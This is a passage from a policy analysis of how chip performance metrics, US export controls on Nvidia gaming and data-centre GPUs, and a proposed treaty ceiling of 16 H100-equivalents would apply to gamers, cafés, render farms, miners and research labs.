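The formula includes neither the size nor the speed of a chip's memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but 141 GB of memory instead of 80. Memory speed matters most when a chip runs a model for one person, because the chip must read every weight again for each new word fragment. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 GB, so dividing the memory's speed by 16 GB gives the maximum number of fragments a chip can produce per second. This maximum is about 209 for the H100 and 112 for the RTX 5090. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but a higher maximum, 250, because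 it reads 4,000 GB a second.

When a chip serves many people at once, it can read each weight once and use it for all of them, so arithmetic speed matters again. Training is similar because many passages of text go through the model together. This supports the drafters' preference for speed, since their ceiling is meant to slow forbidden training. TPP would be a much worse basis for a limit on running models.

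American officials have begun to combine limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of exports to China for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB a second. An article on JD Supra, a website that publishes law firms' articles, describes this bandwidth as the combined speed of the connections between a chip and its memory. The exporter must also report the chip's memory size, the speed of its links to other chips and its peak power use, and an independent American laboratory must test samples.

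A test based on memory speed would group the H20 with the other AI chips, since no gaming card in the table has memory nearly as fast. But no country has yet used such a test to decide what a private person may own, and this one only determines which licence applications are considered.

The speed of links between chips, which TPP also doesn't measure, is the most natural way to tell a gaming card from an AI chip, and it once kept gaming cards out of the rules. The first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied only to chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange at least 600 GB a second with other chips. The RTX 4090 met the first condition but fell far short of the second, so it was exempt. Nvidia easily got around the link condition by selling versions of its AI chips in China with slower links but the same arithmetic speed, and the government dropped the condition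 in October 2023.

### A desktop AI computer

Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI developers, shows how far memory and TPP can diverge. It went on sale in October 2025 for $3,999. Nvidia advertises it at 1,000 trillion operations a second, again on 4-bit numbers with sparsity. Halving that figure to remove the effect of sparsity, then multiplying by 4 bits, gives a TPP of 2,000, about the same as that of the RTX 5070.

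But the Spark has 128 GB of memory, more than ten times as much as that card. At 16 bytes per weight, it can hold everything needed to train a model with 8 billion weights, compared with about 5 billion for the H100 and 2 billion for the RTX 5090. Up to 126 Sparks would fit under the MIRI ceiling, with 16,128 GB of memory between them, compared with 1,280 GB for sixteen H100s.

The Spark's slowness makes this less alarming. Its memory transfers 273 GB a second, and it does at most 125 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A single machine would need two and a half years at top speed to reach 10²² FLOP, the point at which training requires approval. The low score is about right for training from scratch, but it is a poor guide to what the owner could do with an existing model. In fine-tuning, a developer's main problem is often fitting the model into memory, which the Spark makes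 easy.

A rule based on memory size would have the opposite problem. It would cover the Spark, but also computers with large shared memories, which photographers and film editors buy.

### "Designed or marketed for use in data centers"

American export law separates gaming cards from AI chips mainly by purpose. The controls on AI chips don't apply to a chip that scores below 4,800 and that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres. They do apply to gaming cards that score 4,800 or more, including the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090. Because these cards are not data-centre products, the government can let a seller export them under an exception instead of an ordinary licence.

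This test leaves nearly all gamers unaffected, which no technical measure has managed to do. Its weakness is that it can classify two identical chips differently. Nvidia uses the same chip design in the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000, but the RTX PRO 6000 has more cores switched on and three times the memory. Nvidia sells the RTX PRO 6000 in separate versions for workstations and servers. Legal status depends on the product around the chip and how Nvidia sells it.

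*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, recommends keeping the test for now. It argues that chip designers can work around almost any precise technical definition, and that nobody has yet proposed one that is good enough. But it favours replacing the present test with a technical one in the long run, and proposes that manufacturers make their gaming and data-centre products easier to tell apart. It estimates that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer cards in 2025, and five times as fast by 2035. If the gap widens, a technical test would be easier to write.

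The government has found that it can't always take a company's word for what a chip is for. In January 2025 it added a note to the stricter paragraph that requires factories to presume an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip until there is evidence to the contrary (Federal Register, 2025). An approved designer such as Nvidia can supply that evidence. For other designers, a trusted factory or packaging company can confirm that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The RTX 5070 has about 31 billion, so a similar chip from an unapproved designer would be presumed restricted unless other evidence showed it wasn't.

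A test based on marketing would leave a large gap in an ownership ceiling. Export controls apply to sellers, who know which market a product was made for, but a ceiling applies to what an owner has collected. If gaming cards didn't count, someone could keep 1,000 RTX 5090s in a warehouse without monitoring. By TPP, that is 423 H100-equivalents, or 26 times the MIRI ceiling. Even if slow links and half-speed accumulation made the cards only a quarter as useful for training, the warehouse would still be far above the ceiling.

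Scher and colleagues, who see no "bright line" between AI chips and others, avoid this gap by relying on total capacity. They write in their notes that any chips over the ceiling need monitoring if someone could configure them "for training or running AIs". Gaming cards meet that description, so on this reading 38 RTX 5090s would need monitoring whatever their owner used them for.

A contributor to the treaty material on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expects that desktop graphics cards marketed for AI would count as AI chips and come under control, since many of them perform within a factor of three of data-centre chips. The RTX PRO 6000, with about half the performance of an H100, is one example. The contributor also thinks the gap between an H100 and the best consumer cards is probably less than tenfold, but holds these views only weakly. Under the MIRI agreement,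 a single card wouldn't become illegal by counting as an AI chip, but it would be included in the total.

### When home computers scored as supercomputers

The United States has tried before to control computers by a single measure of speed, and home computers caught up with the limit. From the early 1990s, exporters rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes how the government set the limit at 195 MTOPS in 1992, when only a few supercomputers existed, and then kept raising it. From 1996, the government divided countries into four tiers by risk. The later figures in the table are for civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

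| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

From 1996 to 2000, military buyers had a lower limit of 2,000 MTOPS. After reports that American computers had reached Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories, a new law also required sellers to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If one of four departments objected within ten days, the seller needed a licence.

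Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, at the end of August 1999. TechJunkie rates the 450 MHz model at 2,775 MTOPS. HPCwire's *Apple Tries to Get G4 Export Ban Lifted* (1999) reports that Steve Jobs, then Apple's interim chief executive, told an audience in Paris that the American government classed the machine as a supercomputer and prohibited its export to more than 50 countries.

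The word "prohibited" seems too strong, because the G4 was far below the level at which a civilian buyer needed a licence. But notifying the government before each export is hardly practical for a computer sold in shops. An Associated Press report in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000) confirms that Apple couldn't market the G4 in those countries until January.

By then the government had already agreed that the limit was out of date. Four weeks before the G4 came out, the Bureau of Export Administration (1999) issued a rule raising the notification level from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS. But Congress had required a wait of about six months after the president reported such a change, so the new level did not take effect until 23 January 2000 (Federal Register, 1999). An ordinary desktop therefore remained subject to the old limit for almost five months.

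Japan had a similar problem with a games console in the spring of 2000, although its rules didn't use MTOPS. The trade ministry required special permits to export Sony's PlayStation 2. This was because the console processed images quickly enough for use in missile guidance, according to Japanese newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. Quang Hong of the games industry site Gamasutra wrote that Sony would have needed a licence to export more than one console at a time.

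Japan's trade ministry eased its export limits on the PlayStation2 within weeks. *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (Widescreen Review, 2000) quotes the trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, calling the console "a general-purpose product". The hardware had not changed, but Japan had begun to classify it by what people bought it for rather than what it could do, much as American law now does with gaming cards.

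Critics of MTOPS made the same objections that people now make to TPP. *Export Controls*, a December 2000 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, was one of three official or expert studies within five months that called for abandoning the measure. The auditors complained that MTOPS took no account of how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory or how its parts were connected. Defenders replied that a flawed standard was better than none. In January 2001, President Clinton supported ending the controls because they lacked a meaningful standard, but the law required him to keep them.

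GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) criticized the repeated increases. It counted seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the limit almost a thousandfold. The government had justified the last one by predicting that ten companies would soon sell servers near 190,000 MTOPS, but the auditors found only one that did. They also found hardly any analysis of how foreign armed forces might use such machines. The State Department answered that controls no longer worked because countries could link smaller computers together, although a Defense Department analysis had concluded that a linked group couldn't match a single powerful machine.

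In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, replaced MTOPS with a measure that counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. Scientists need this precision for simulations, including those of nuclear weapons, but games don't. The measure still separates scientific hardware from gaming hardware well, since an H100 is at least 20 times as fast as an RTX 5090 on 64-bit numbers. No similar difference separates AI from games, because AI relies on short numbers and matrix units, and games now use both.

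Consumer hardware would eventually reach a ceiling measured in TPP, as it did with MTOPS, though not soon. Nvidia's best gaming card scored 2,272 TPP in 2020 and 6,704 in 2025, roughly a threefold rise in a little over four years. If that pace continued, a single card would reach 16 H100-equivalents around 2040. Officials in the 1990s could raise their limit because they mainly wanted to stay ahead of other countries, and a computer that everyone could buy gave no country an advantage. The MIRI ceiling is meant to keep private owners from training a dangerous model, and a chip can be used for that however many people own one.

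## What export controls have done to gaming cards

American controls on chip sales to China are the closest thing to a real test of AI rules that cover gaming cards. The Commerce Department designed them to hold back China's AI laboratories and military, but since November 2023 they have also applied to any gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 or more. They therefore give some evidence of how card makers and buyers respond when a legal limit covers some consumer cards but not others.

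### How the RTX 4090 came under control

In October 2023 Nvidia told investors that products including six data-centre chips and the RTX 4090 would need a licence under the new American thresholds, Export Compliance Daily reported in *Nvidia Confirms New US Controls Will Affect Some of Its Chips, Products* (2023). The RTX 4090's total processing performance (TPP) was 5,285, about 10 per cent above the limit. According to PC Gamer's *No more Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs for China*, no gaming card had been on the American list before.

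In a second filing a week later, Nvidia said the government had told it that the controls now applied immediately to chips that scored at least 4,800 and were designed or marketed for data centres, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). This brought forward the date only for data-centre chips. The RTX 4090, which the filing didn't mention, still came under control on 17 November with the rest of the rule, although TechSpot's *Nvidia RTX 4090 looks to have escaped China ban* had suggested that the card might be exempt.

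The rule also affected the manufacture of cards for other countries. According to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Restricts Exports of NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 to China* (2023), factories in China assembled both Nvidia's own RTX 4090 and its partners' versions. Sending chips to those factories also counts as an export. In *U.S. Govt Restricts Shipments of GeForce RTX 4090 to China, Other Countries*, Tom's Hardware expected most brands to move the work to Taiwan, where they are based. The exception was Colorful, one of the world's largest graphics card makers, which operates only in China.

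### The cards Nvidia made for China

Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D, a slightly weaker card that went on sale in China in January 2024, and later released two more. The table compares the three with the cards sold elsewhere, using Nvidia's published specifications.

| Card | On sale | Cores | Memory | Memory speed | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 16,384 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB a second | 5,285 |
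| RTX 4090 D | January 2024 | 14,592 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB a second | 4,707 |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 21,760 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB a second | 6,704 |
| RTX 5090 D | January 2025 | 21,760 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB a second | 4,750 |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | August 2025 | 21,760 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB a second | 4,750 |

All three Chinese cards score just under 4,800. To make the 4090 D, Nvidia switched off 11 per cent of the cores, including 11 per cent of the matrix units. Early reviews found it about 5 per cent slower than the RTX 4090 in games and about 10 per cent slower in AI tasks. Games slowed less because they also depend on parts that Nvidia left unchanged, such as the memory.

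The RTX 5090 was 40 per cent above the limit, so a similar cut in cores would have ruined it as a gaming card. For the 5090 D, Nvidia instead kept every core and slowed the matrix arithmetic by 29 per cent. Reviewers saw practically no difference in games, which seldom use the matrix units fully. The slower arithmetic also makes little difference to someone running a finished model at home, because memory speed usually limits how fast the model runs. With a model of 8 billion weights, both cards can produce at most about 112 word fragments a second.

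The V2 has a quarter less memory, and that memory is a quarter slower, which lowers that maximum to 84. In early tests, it ran games within a few per cent of the 5090 D's speed. Nvidia probably made the change because the American government began in April 2025 to restrict sales to China by memory speed as well as computing speed. A bill now before Congress sets one of its limits at a memory speed of 1,400 GB a second, slightly above the V2's.

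The government tolerated these redesigns, though it had threatened to block them. According to Unlock Blockchain, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in December 2023 that if a chip was redesigned around a limit to allow AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The 4090 D came out a few weeks later and stayed legal. Nvidia had consulted American officials while developing it, and the redesign slowed AI work only modestly. If Raimondo's warning had applied to every chip that remained useful for AI, no high-end gaming card could have been allowed.

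### The exception for consumer cards

In principle, Chinese customers can still lawfully obtain the full RTX 4090 or RTX 5090. A licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) covers exports to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* excludes chips that both meet the stricter thresholds and were designed or marketed for data centres. Gaming cards above the 4,800 performance threshold therefore qualify, as do some weaker data-centre chips.

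The seller needs a written purchase order and must notify the Bureau at least 25 days before the first shipment. The notice gives the card's TPP and performance density, and includes a data sheet or other document showing how the maker designed and markets it. Officials then have 25 days to confirm that the seller may use the exception or demand an ordinary licence application. Days when the government is shut down don't count. The seller can ship more of the same product to the same user without a new notice until shipments exceed the quantity or value it declared, which may be an estimate of future sales. The seller can't use the exception for buyers who need a licence for other reasons, such as companies on the American blacklist.

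A second exception applies to countries outside the embargo group that still face chip controls, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. It requires the purchase order but no notice. The Bureau introduced it in April 2024 through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).

The procedure suits a film studio ordering 200 cards much better than a shop selling them one at a time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available* explains that each notice may name only one final recipient and one end user, and that a distributor may not be a party to it. A retailer can't know who will buy its stock, so the exception is little use to ordinary gamers. This probably explains why Nvidia made separate cards for China.

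### Prices and supply in China

The controls raised prices before they took effect. In October 2023 the RTX 4090 sold out in China and its price doubled, according to *La RTX 4090 ne fait déjà plus partie des produits interdits*, from the French hardware site Cowcotland. This evidence is thin, because a short news item can't distinguish panic buying by gamers from bulk buying by AI companies or resellers. Meanwhile, Nvidia was reportedly rushing its remaining stock into the country before the deadline, according to Law's *NVIDIA Rushing RTX 4090 Shipments To China Before US Export Ban* (2023).

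In the longer run, the main effect on Chinese gamers has been weaker cards at the same official prices. Nvidia set the official price of the 4090 D at 12,999 yuan, the same as for the full RTX 4090. The 5090 D and the V2 both had an official price of 16,499 yuan, although the V2 has less memory. Buyers of these cards lost a few per cent of their speed in games, which is a small loss compared with going without a high-end card.

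A study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) concludes that, despite the export controls, Chinese organisations were probably using consumer cards for small and medium-sized AI jobs. It cites news reports that Chinese resellers were stockpiling the cards and that workshops were refitting them for data centres.

### Could a stockpile of gaming cards replace AI chips?

The same study is the most detailed estimate of how much AI computing power China could gain from gaming cards. It appears to date from 2024, since it recommends that Congress approve a budget request for fiscal year 2025 and treats OpenAI's GPT-5 as a future model. IAPS simulated a Chinese buyer, "the stockpiler", who collects as many high-end consumer cards as possible until 2035.

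In the *baseline* scenario, the stockpiler imports cards legally but holds back enough to avoid provoking tighter controls. According to the study, this is likely if China's own chipmaking stays weak and American policy barely changes. The *massive investment* scenario, which the study treats as an implausible upper bound, assumes very large legal imports with no American response. In the *improved enforcement* scenario, the stockpiler can buy fewer cards legally and gets some through smuggling.

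The study estimates a stockpile of hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement would cut that number by roughly two-thirds. The study estimates that the larger stockpile could be used to quickly reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and within five years to train a model with as much computation as the researchers expected for GPT-5. It wouldn't be enough for China to keep up with the leading American companies.

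A rough calculation makes the GPT-4 claim plausible. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Running at 30 per cent of their top training speed of 165 trillion operations a second, 100,000 RTX 4090s would do about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and finish in 47 days. The engineering would be the hard part. The study lists problems with driver software, the cards' shape and Nvidia's refusal to support consumer cards in data centres, but predicts that a large engineering effort could overcome them.

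The main attraction of consumer cards is their price. The study found that a high-end consumer card cost less than a tenth as much as a data-centre chip and gave three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money. At its launch price of $1,999, the RTX 5090 provides 3.35 points of TPP per dollar, 6.6 times the 0.51 provided by an H100 at $31,000. GeForce cards run at half speed in ordinary training, which reduces the advantage to 3.3 times. Neither ratio includes the cost of the servers, electricity and labour needed to run two or three times as many chips.

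That advantage has since shrunk. At its November 2026 American price of $6,599, the RTX 5090 gives twice the theoretical performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, but the half-speed limit cancels this advantage. Data-centre chips also train large models several times faster, so a buyer who can get either kind would have little reason to prefer gaming cards.

Chinese developers have relied mainly on AI chips rather than gaming cards. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s, a data-centre chip that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI computing power and equal the combined TPP of about two million RTX 4090s.

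According to the study, the scale of any stockpiling depends mostly on how many AI chips China can make for itself, and also on smuggling and access to rented chips abroad. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). That article is an opinion piece by a former congressman who opposes further controls, and chip counts don't measure speed. Still, the growth supports the study's expectation that gaming cards would provide at most a fifth as much computing power as Chinese-made AI chips.

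Several of the study's recommendations would affect people who buy gaming cards:

- The Bureau should refuse the NAC exception to blacklisted organisations and to any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI jobs.
- It should track where consumer cards go, and require sellers who use the exception to investigate their customers.
- Congress should confirm that the Bureau may restrict high-end consumer cards, and raise its budget from $191 million to $223 million.
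- Manufacturers should void the warranty and withdraw support for consumer cards that they suspect Chinese data centres are using.

The proposal about future cards could hurt gamers most. More memory would make a card better for both AI and games, so an improvement that gamers wanted might also make the card harder to export.

### The January 2026 rule

A January 2026 rule lets the Bureau approve some AI chips for China case by case, including Nvidia's H200. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes this as reopening a path for H200 sales, and says it sent mixed signals while Congress was trying to restrict remote access to the same kind of chip. The administration had become willing to license a data-centre chip with three times the score of an RTX 4090, while sellers of the gaming card still had to give notice.

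The rule caps a product's exports to China at half its sales to American customers. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that this would allow about 890,000 chips. Measured by TPP, that quota equals about 2.7 million RTX 4090s. According to IFP, another American think tank, agencies must also refuse sales that would divert chips from American customers. Astral Codex Ten adds that chipmakers must certify that buyers check their own customers' identities and protect the chips from theft.

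Few of these sales seem likely to happen. China has its own restrictions, including the January instruction to buy H200s only in special circumstances. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a server card that Nvidia built for the Chinese market. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by late 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China.

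### Location checks and the bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to show that advanced chips have stayed at their intended destinations. One method is for a trusted server to send a signal to the chip and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away.

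As first written, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) could have applied to gaming cards. It would have required location verification within 180 days on any covered product. The matching Senate bill defined covered products by export category, according to PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high-end GPUs*. Those categories include gaming cards such as the RTX 4090. Supporters said they had only ever meant the bill to cover data-centre chips, the think tank CSIS notes in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

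The text has since become narrower. A House committee approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), and in June its sponsor offered a version as an addition to the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) does not direct the Commerce Secretary to require checks on exported chips that are "not designed or marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use", to apply the rules to chips inside the United States, or to require kill switches or location checks that need new hardware. American gamers would therefore notice no change. The wording removes any duty to track gaming cards but does not forbid tracking them.

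The amendment also allows less intrusive methods, such as regular audits or a statement from a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for. It sets a deadline of one year for the first checks, twice as long as in the original bill. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman objects that this is too slow and that an owner could hide chips before a scheduled inspection. Rehman, who has no legal training, was writing about the committee's version, but the amendment has the same deadline and also calls the audits "periodic".

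A companion bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would require a licence for AI chip sales to China and ban sales of the most powerful chips. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), by the bill's Republican sponsor, Brian Mast, excludes all products that are not designed or marketed for data centres, whatever their score. Without this exclusion, the bill's thresholds would cover most of Nvidia's current gaming range, including the RTX 5070. Any new card with the 5070's score and density would be banned outright, because the thresholds are much lower for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026. The exclusion is more generous to gaming cards than the existing regulations, which would stay in force. Mast told his committee that "this is not about kids playing Halo on their televisions", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The committee approved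 the bill by 42 votes to 2.

Eastland reports that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to put both bills into the final defence package. People familiar with the talks told her that the bills had changed little. Congress had not yet passed the package.

### From export control to a domestic cap

A domestic cap with a fixed threshold for individual cards would gradually cover cheaper products, as the MTOPS limit did. The RTX 5080, which launched at about half the price of a top card, scores 3,602, so a successor one-third faster would cross the current threshold of 4,800.

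An ownership ceiling gives manufacturers less reason than export law does to design cards that fall just under a threshold. Under export law, a small reduction in speed makes a controlled card freely saleable. The MIRI ceiling adds up the scores of all the cards one owner has, so a slower card only raises the number allowed. One owner could have 53 of the 4090 D instead of 47 full RTX 4090s. The difference would be larger for the 5090 D, with a limit of 53 cards instead of 37 full RTX 5090s. Neither difference matters to someone with one or two cards.

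China was also only part of Nvidia's market, so the company could sell weaker cards there and full-strength ones everywhere else. This limited the effect on gamers worldwide but left a supply of full-strength cards that people could smuggle into China. If every major country imposed a cap, smugglers would have fewer places to buy those cards, but Nvidia would have to replace its normal card with a weaker one instead of selling both.

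Export controls that one country adopts alone may also help rival suppliers abroad. The Townhall article compares the chip controls with American restrictions on satellite exports in 1998, which its author voted for. Foreign companies responded by building satellites without American parts, and he argues that chip controls are helping Huawei in the same way. This objection is much weaker against the MIRI agreement or Plan A, in which China would have to limit its own chips too.

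Export controls can also succeed even if many cards get through, because their purpose is to keep China behind. The IAPS study focused on stockpiles of hundreds of thousands of cards, and a few thousand would hardly matter at that scale. Under the MIRI ceiling, just 48 RTX 4090s in one building would need monitoring. Enforcing that would require far more detailed knowledge of who owns which cards than American export controls ever have.

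Export controls have never had to deal with existing owners. The 2023 rule stopped sales but didn't require anyone in China to register, move or give up an RTX 4090 they already had. An ownership ceiling would apply to existing owners from its first day, and three years of export controls provide no evidence of how many would comply.

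## Games, rendering, mining and small laboratories under a ceiling

Hardly any private person would exceed the MIRI agreement's ceiling of 16 H100-equivalents, but some ordinary businesses would, and so would many university departments.

| Holding | Hardware assumed | H100-equivalents | Above 16? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gamer | 1 RTX 5090 | 0.4 | no |
| Rendering workstation | 4 RTX PRO 6000 | 2.0 | no |
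| University research group | 8 A100 | 2.5 | no |
| Internet café | 50 RTX 5090 | 21 | yes |
| Start-up | 24 H100, in three servers | 24 | yes |
| GPU mining site | 500 RTX 3090 | 72 | yes |
| Film render farm | 200 RTX PRO 6000 | 101 | yes |
| Cloud-gaming site | 1,000 RTX 5080 | 227 | yes |

The A100, the data-centre chip that Nvidia sold before the H100, has a TPP of 4,992. The hardware in each row is an illustration. Real holdings vary widely, and some film studios render on ordinary processors, so their total would be much lower.

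The cloud-gaming provider runs games in a data centre and streams the picture to its customers. It would have the least trouble complying, because its cards are already in a building that inspectors could visit. The café would have to give up most of its defining features to comply.

### The internet café

Fifty RTX 5090s are 13 more than the ceiling allows. Few cafés would buy that many, since the cards alone would cost $330,000 at November 2026 US prices. Fifty RTX 5070s total only 6.2 H100-equivalents. But the RTX 5070, a mid-priced card from 2025, scores almost as high as the best gaming card of 2020. If mid-priced cards keep trailing the top ones by about five years, an ordinary café with fifty PCs will exceed the ceiling around 2030.

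The owner probably couldn't avoid monitoring by arguing that gaming cards aren't AI chips, because Scher and colleagues want it to cover any chips above the threshold that someone could configure for AI.

Deleting the clause that counts chips together because they are in the same place would not be enough either. Fifty PCs with ordinary one-gigabit connections have a combined 50 gigabits a second, twice the threshold for a networked cluster.

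None of the agreement's exemptions fits the café either. The exemptions for safe activities apply to training runs, and the café doesn't train anything. Another clause lets inspectors adjust their methods to the likelihood that a site is used for AI. That would make visits to a café brief, but its PCs would still have to be in a declared facility. The drafters expect small clusters to move into shared buildings and their owners to connect remotely, so the café's customers would play games streamed from elsewhere.

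The technical annex could solve the problem by counting cards at the speed they reach in normal training, with 32-bit running totals. This would cut the café's total by half, to about 10.6. It would also halve the total for a warehouse full of gaming cards, in effect raising the ceiling for everyone who uses them.

A narrower exemption could cover gaming cards in separate PCs with slow connections, since PCs linked this way are bad at training a model together. Suppose the café's PCs trained a model with 1 billion weights, processing a million word fragments between updates. The processing for each update takes 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or about 1.4 seconds for fifty RTX 5090s at 40 per cent of their training speed. The PCs would then have to combine their corrections to the weights. By the usual method, each would send about 4 GB, which takes 32 seconds over a one-gigabit link, so the cards would be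 idle more than 95 per cent of the time.

An exemption for premises open to the public seems workable, since an inspector can easily check that a café has customers and ordinary network cables, but the drafters haven't written one. Researchers are working on training methods that exchange data less often, which would weaken the case for such an exemption. The agreement restricts research on training spread over many sites for the same reason.

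### What non-AI uses need from a chip

Whether an owner could manage with a slower card or a monitored data centre depends on which parts of the chip the work uses.

*Games* draw the scene mostly with 32-bit arithmetic on the GPU's ordinary cores, helped by ray-tracing circuits. They use the matrix units for AI upscaling, as in DLSS. Slower matrix units have little effect on games at present, as the RTX 5090 D showed in China, but the effect would grow if games relied more on AI to generate images. Remote play is harder to accept because of the delay. At 60 frames a second, a new picture is due every 17 milliseconds, and a data centre 1,000 kilometres away adds at least 10 milliseconds, before any time for compressing the video. Competitive shooter players will notice that delay, though chess players won't.

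*3D rendering* computes how light bounces around a scene. It needs the same cores and ray-tracing circuits as games, plus enough memory to hold the whole scene. It uses matrix units mainly to remove grain from the finished image. A 90-minute film has about 130,000 frames, and each can be rendered on a separate machine with no link to the others. A monitored data centre would therefore suit final rendering well, and many studios already rent one. Artists would still want a card at their desks to see changes as they make them.

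*Video editing* relies on a separate circuit for compressing and decompressing footage, which an AI restriction needn't affect. Colour correction and most effects run on the ordinary cores, though newer tools for removing noise or cutting out a person's outline use the matrix units. File size is the obstacle to remote work, since a terabyte of footage takes 22 hours to upload at 100 megabits a second.

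*Molecular simulation* calculates the forces between atoms, moves every atom slightly, and repeats. Each step usually covers about two millionths of a nanosecond, so simulating one microsecond takes 500 million steps, one after another. Most of this is 32-bit arithmetic, which gaming cards do quickly and cheaply without using their matrix units. A run can last for weeks unattended, so it could equally well take place in a data centre. Programs that predict a protein's shape with a neural network, however, do need matrix units.

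Weather and physics codes divide the air, a star or an engine into millions of cells and update each one from its neighbours. Many use 64-bit numbers, which gaming cards handle slowly. They also need fast memory, and fast links between chips because neighbouring cells are often on different ones. Scientists who run these codes can't switch to gaming cards, so they would come under monitoring. Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among their examples of covered clusters.

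Monitoring could slow this work. The agreement allows officials to restrict the links between chips, the chips' speed, their memory bandwidth or the precision of their arithmetic, in order to tell permitted work from forbidden training. A limit on links wouldn't affect a render farm but could severely slow a weather simulation. If only 64-bit arithmetic were allowed, older weather simulations would still run well, but the render farm would have to stop. Officials would therefore have to choose restrictions for each kind of user, and a university cluster that serves all of them would be the hardest case. If officials can't verify what a cluster is doing, its owner has to switch it off.

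### Cryptocurrency mining

Miners of Bitcoin and similar currencies compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. The computer guesses repeatedly, putting one number after another through a scrambling formula called a hash and checking each result. Bitcoin miners use chips with this one formula built into the circuits. *Ethereum Emissions* (2021) explains that these machines can mine only Bitcoin and related coins. They therefore can't train a neural network, so there would be no reason to count them under an ownership ceiling. The agreement would affect them only through its trade rule, which would require permission to sell advanced chips of any kind, including the latest Bitcoin chips, to countries outside the agreement.

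The mining puzzle for Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, depended on memory speed, so people mined it mainly on GPUs, and someone with a few spare cards could take part. Ethereum mining was large enough that Nvidia built a limiter into some gaming cards to discourage miners.

In September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining and began choosing who adds the next block of transactions from among people who deposit coins as security. The Block's *What's Left for Ethereum GPU Miners After The Merge* reports that the owner of Bitpro, a dealer in used GPUs, had warned that Ethereum accounted for 95 per cent of GPU miners' income. Many miners moved to smaller coins anyway. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2023) estimates that at least 12 per cent of Ethereum's former mining power was still operating, partly because some owners were speculating on prices or using the heat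 at home.

That remainder was still substantial. Just before the change, Ethereum's miners were making roughly 870 trillion guesses a second, and an RTX 3090 managed about 120 million. Twelve per cent of the total would take about 870,000 such cards, or about 125,000 H100-equivalents by TPP. This is a rough upper estimate, because specialised machines supplied part of the power, and the number has probably fallen since 2023 as cards wore out or their owners moved them to better-paid work. The mining companies Hut 8 and HIVE, for example, moved their GPUs to AI and scientific computing.

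A miner would need 112 RTX 3090s to exceed the ceiling. At their rated 350 watts each, the cards would draw 39 kilowatts, as much as 22 ordinary American household circuits can supply. They would fit in a garage, but running them would require an industrial power connection, so most people who mine at home would be far below the ceiling. Commercial sites would be above it. Their operators could mine just as well in a monitored building, but they chose their present sites for cheap electricity and might go out of business if they moved somewhere it costs more.

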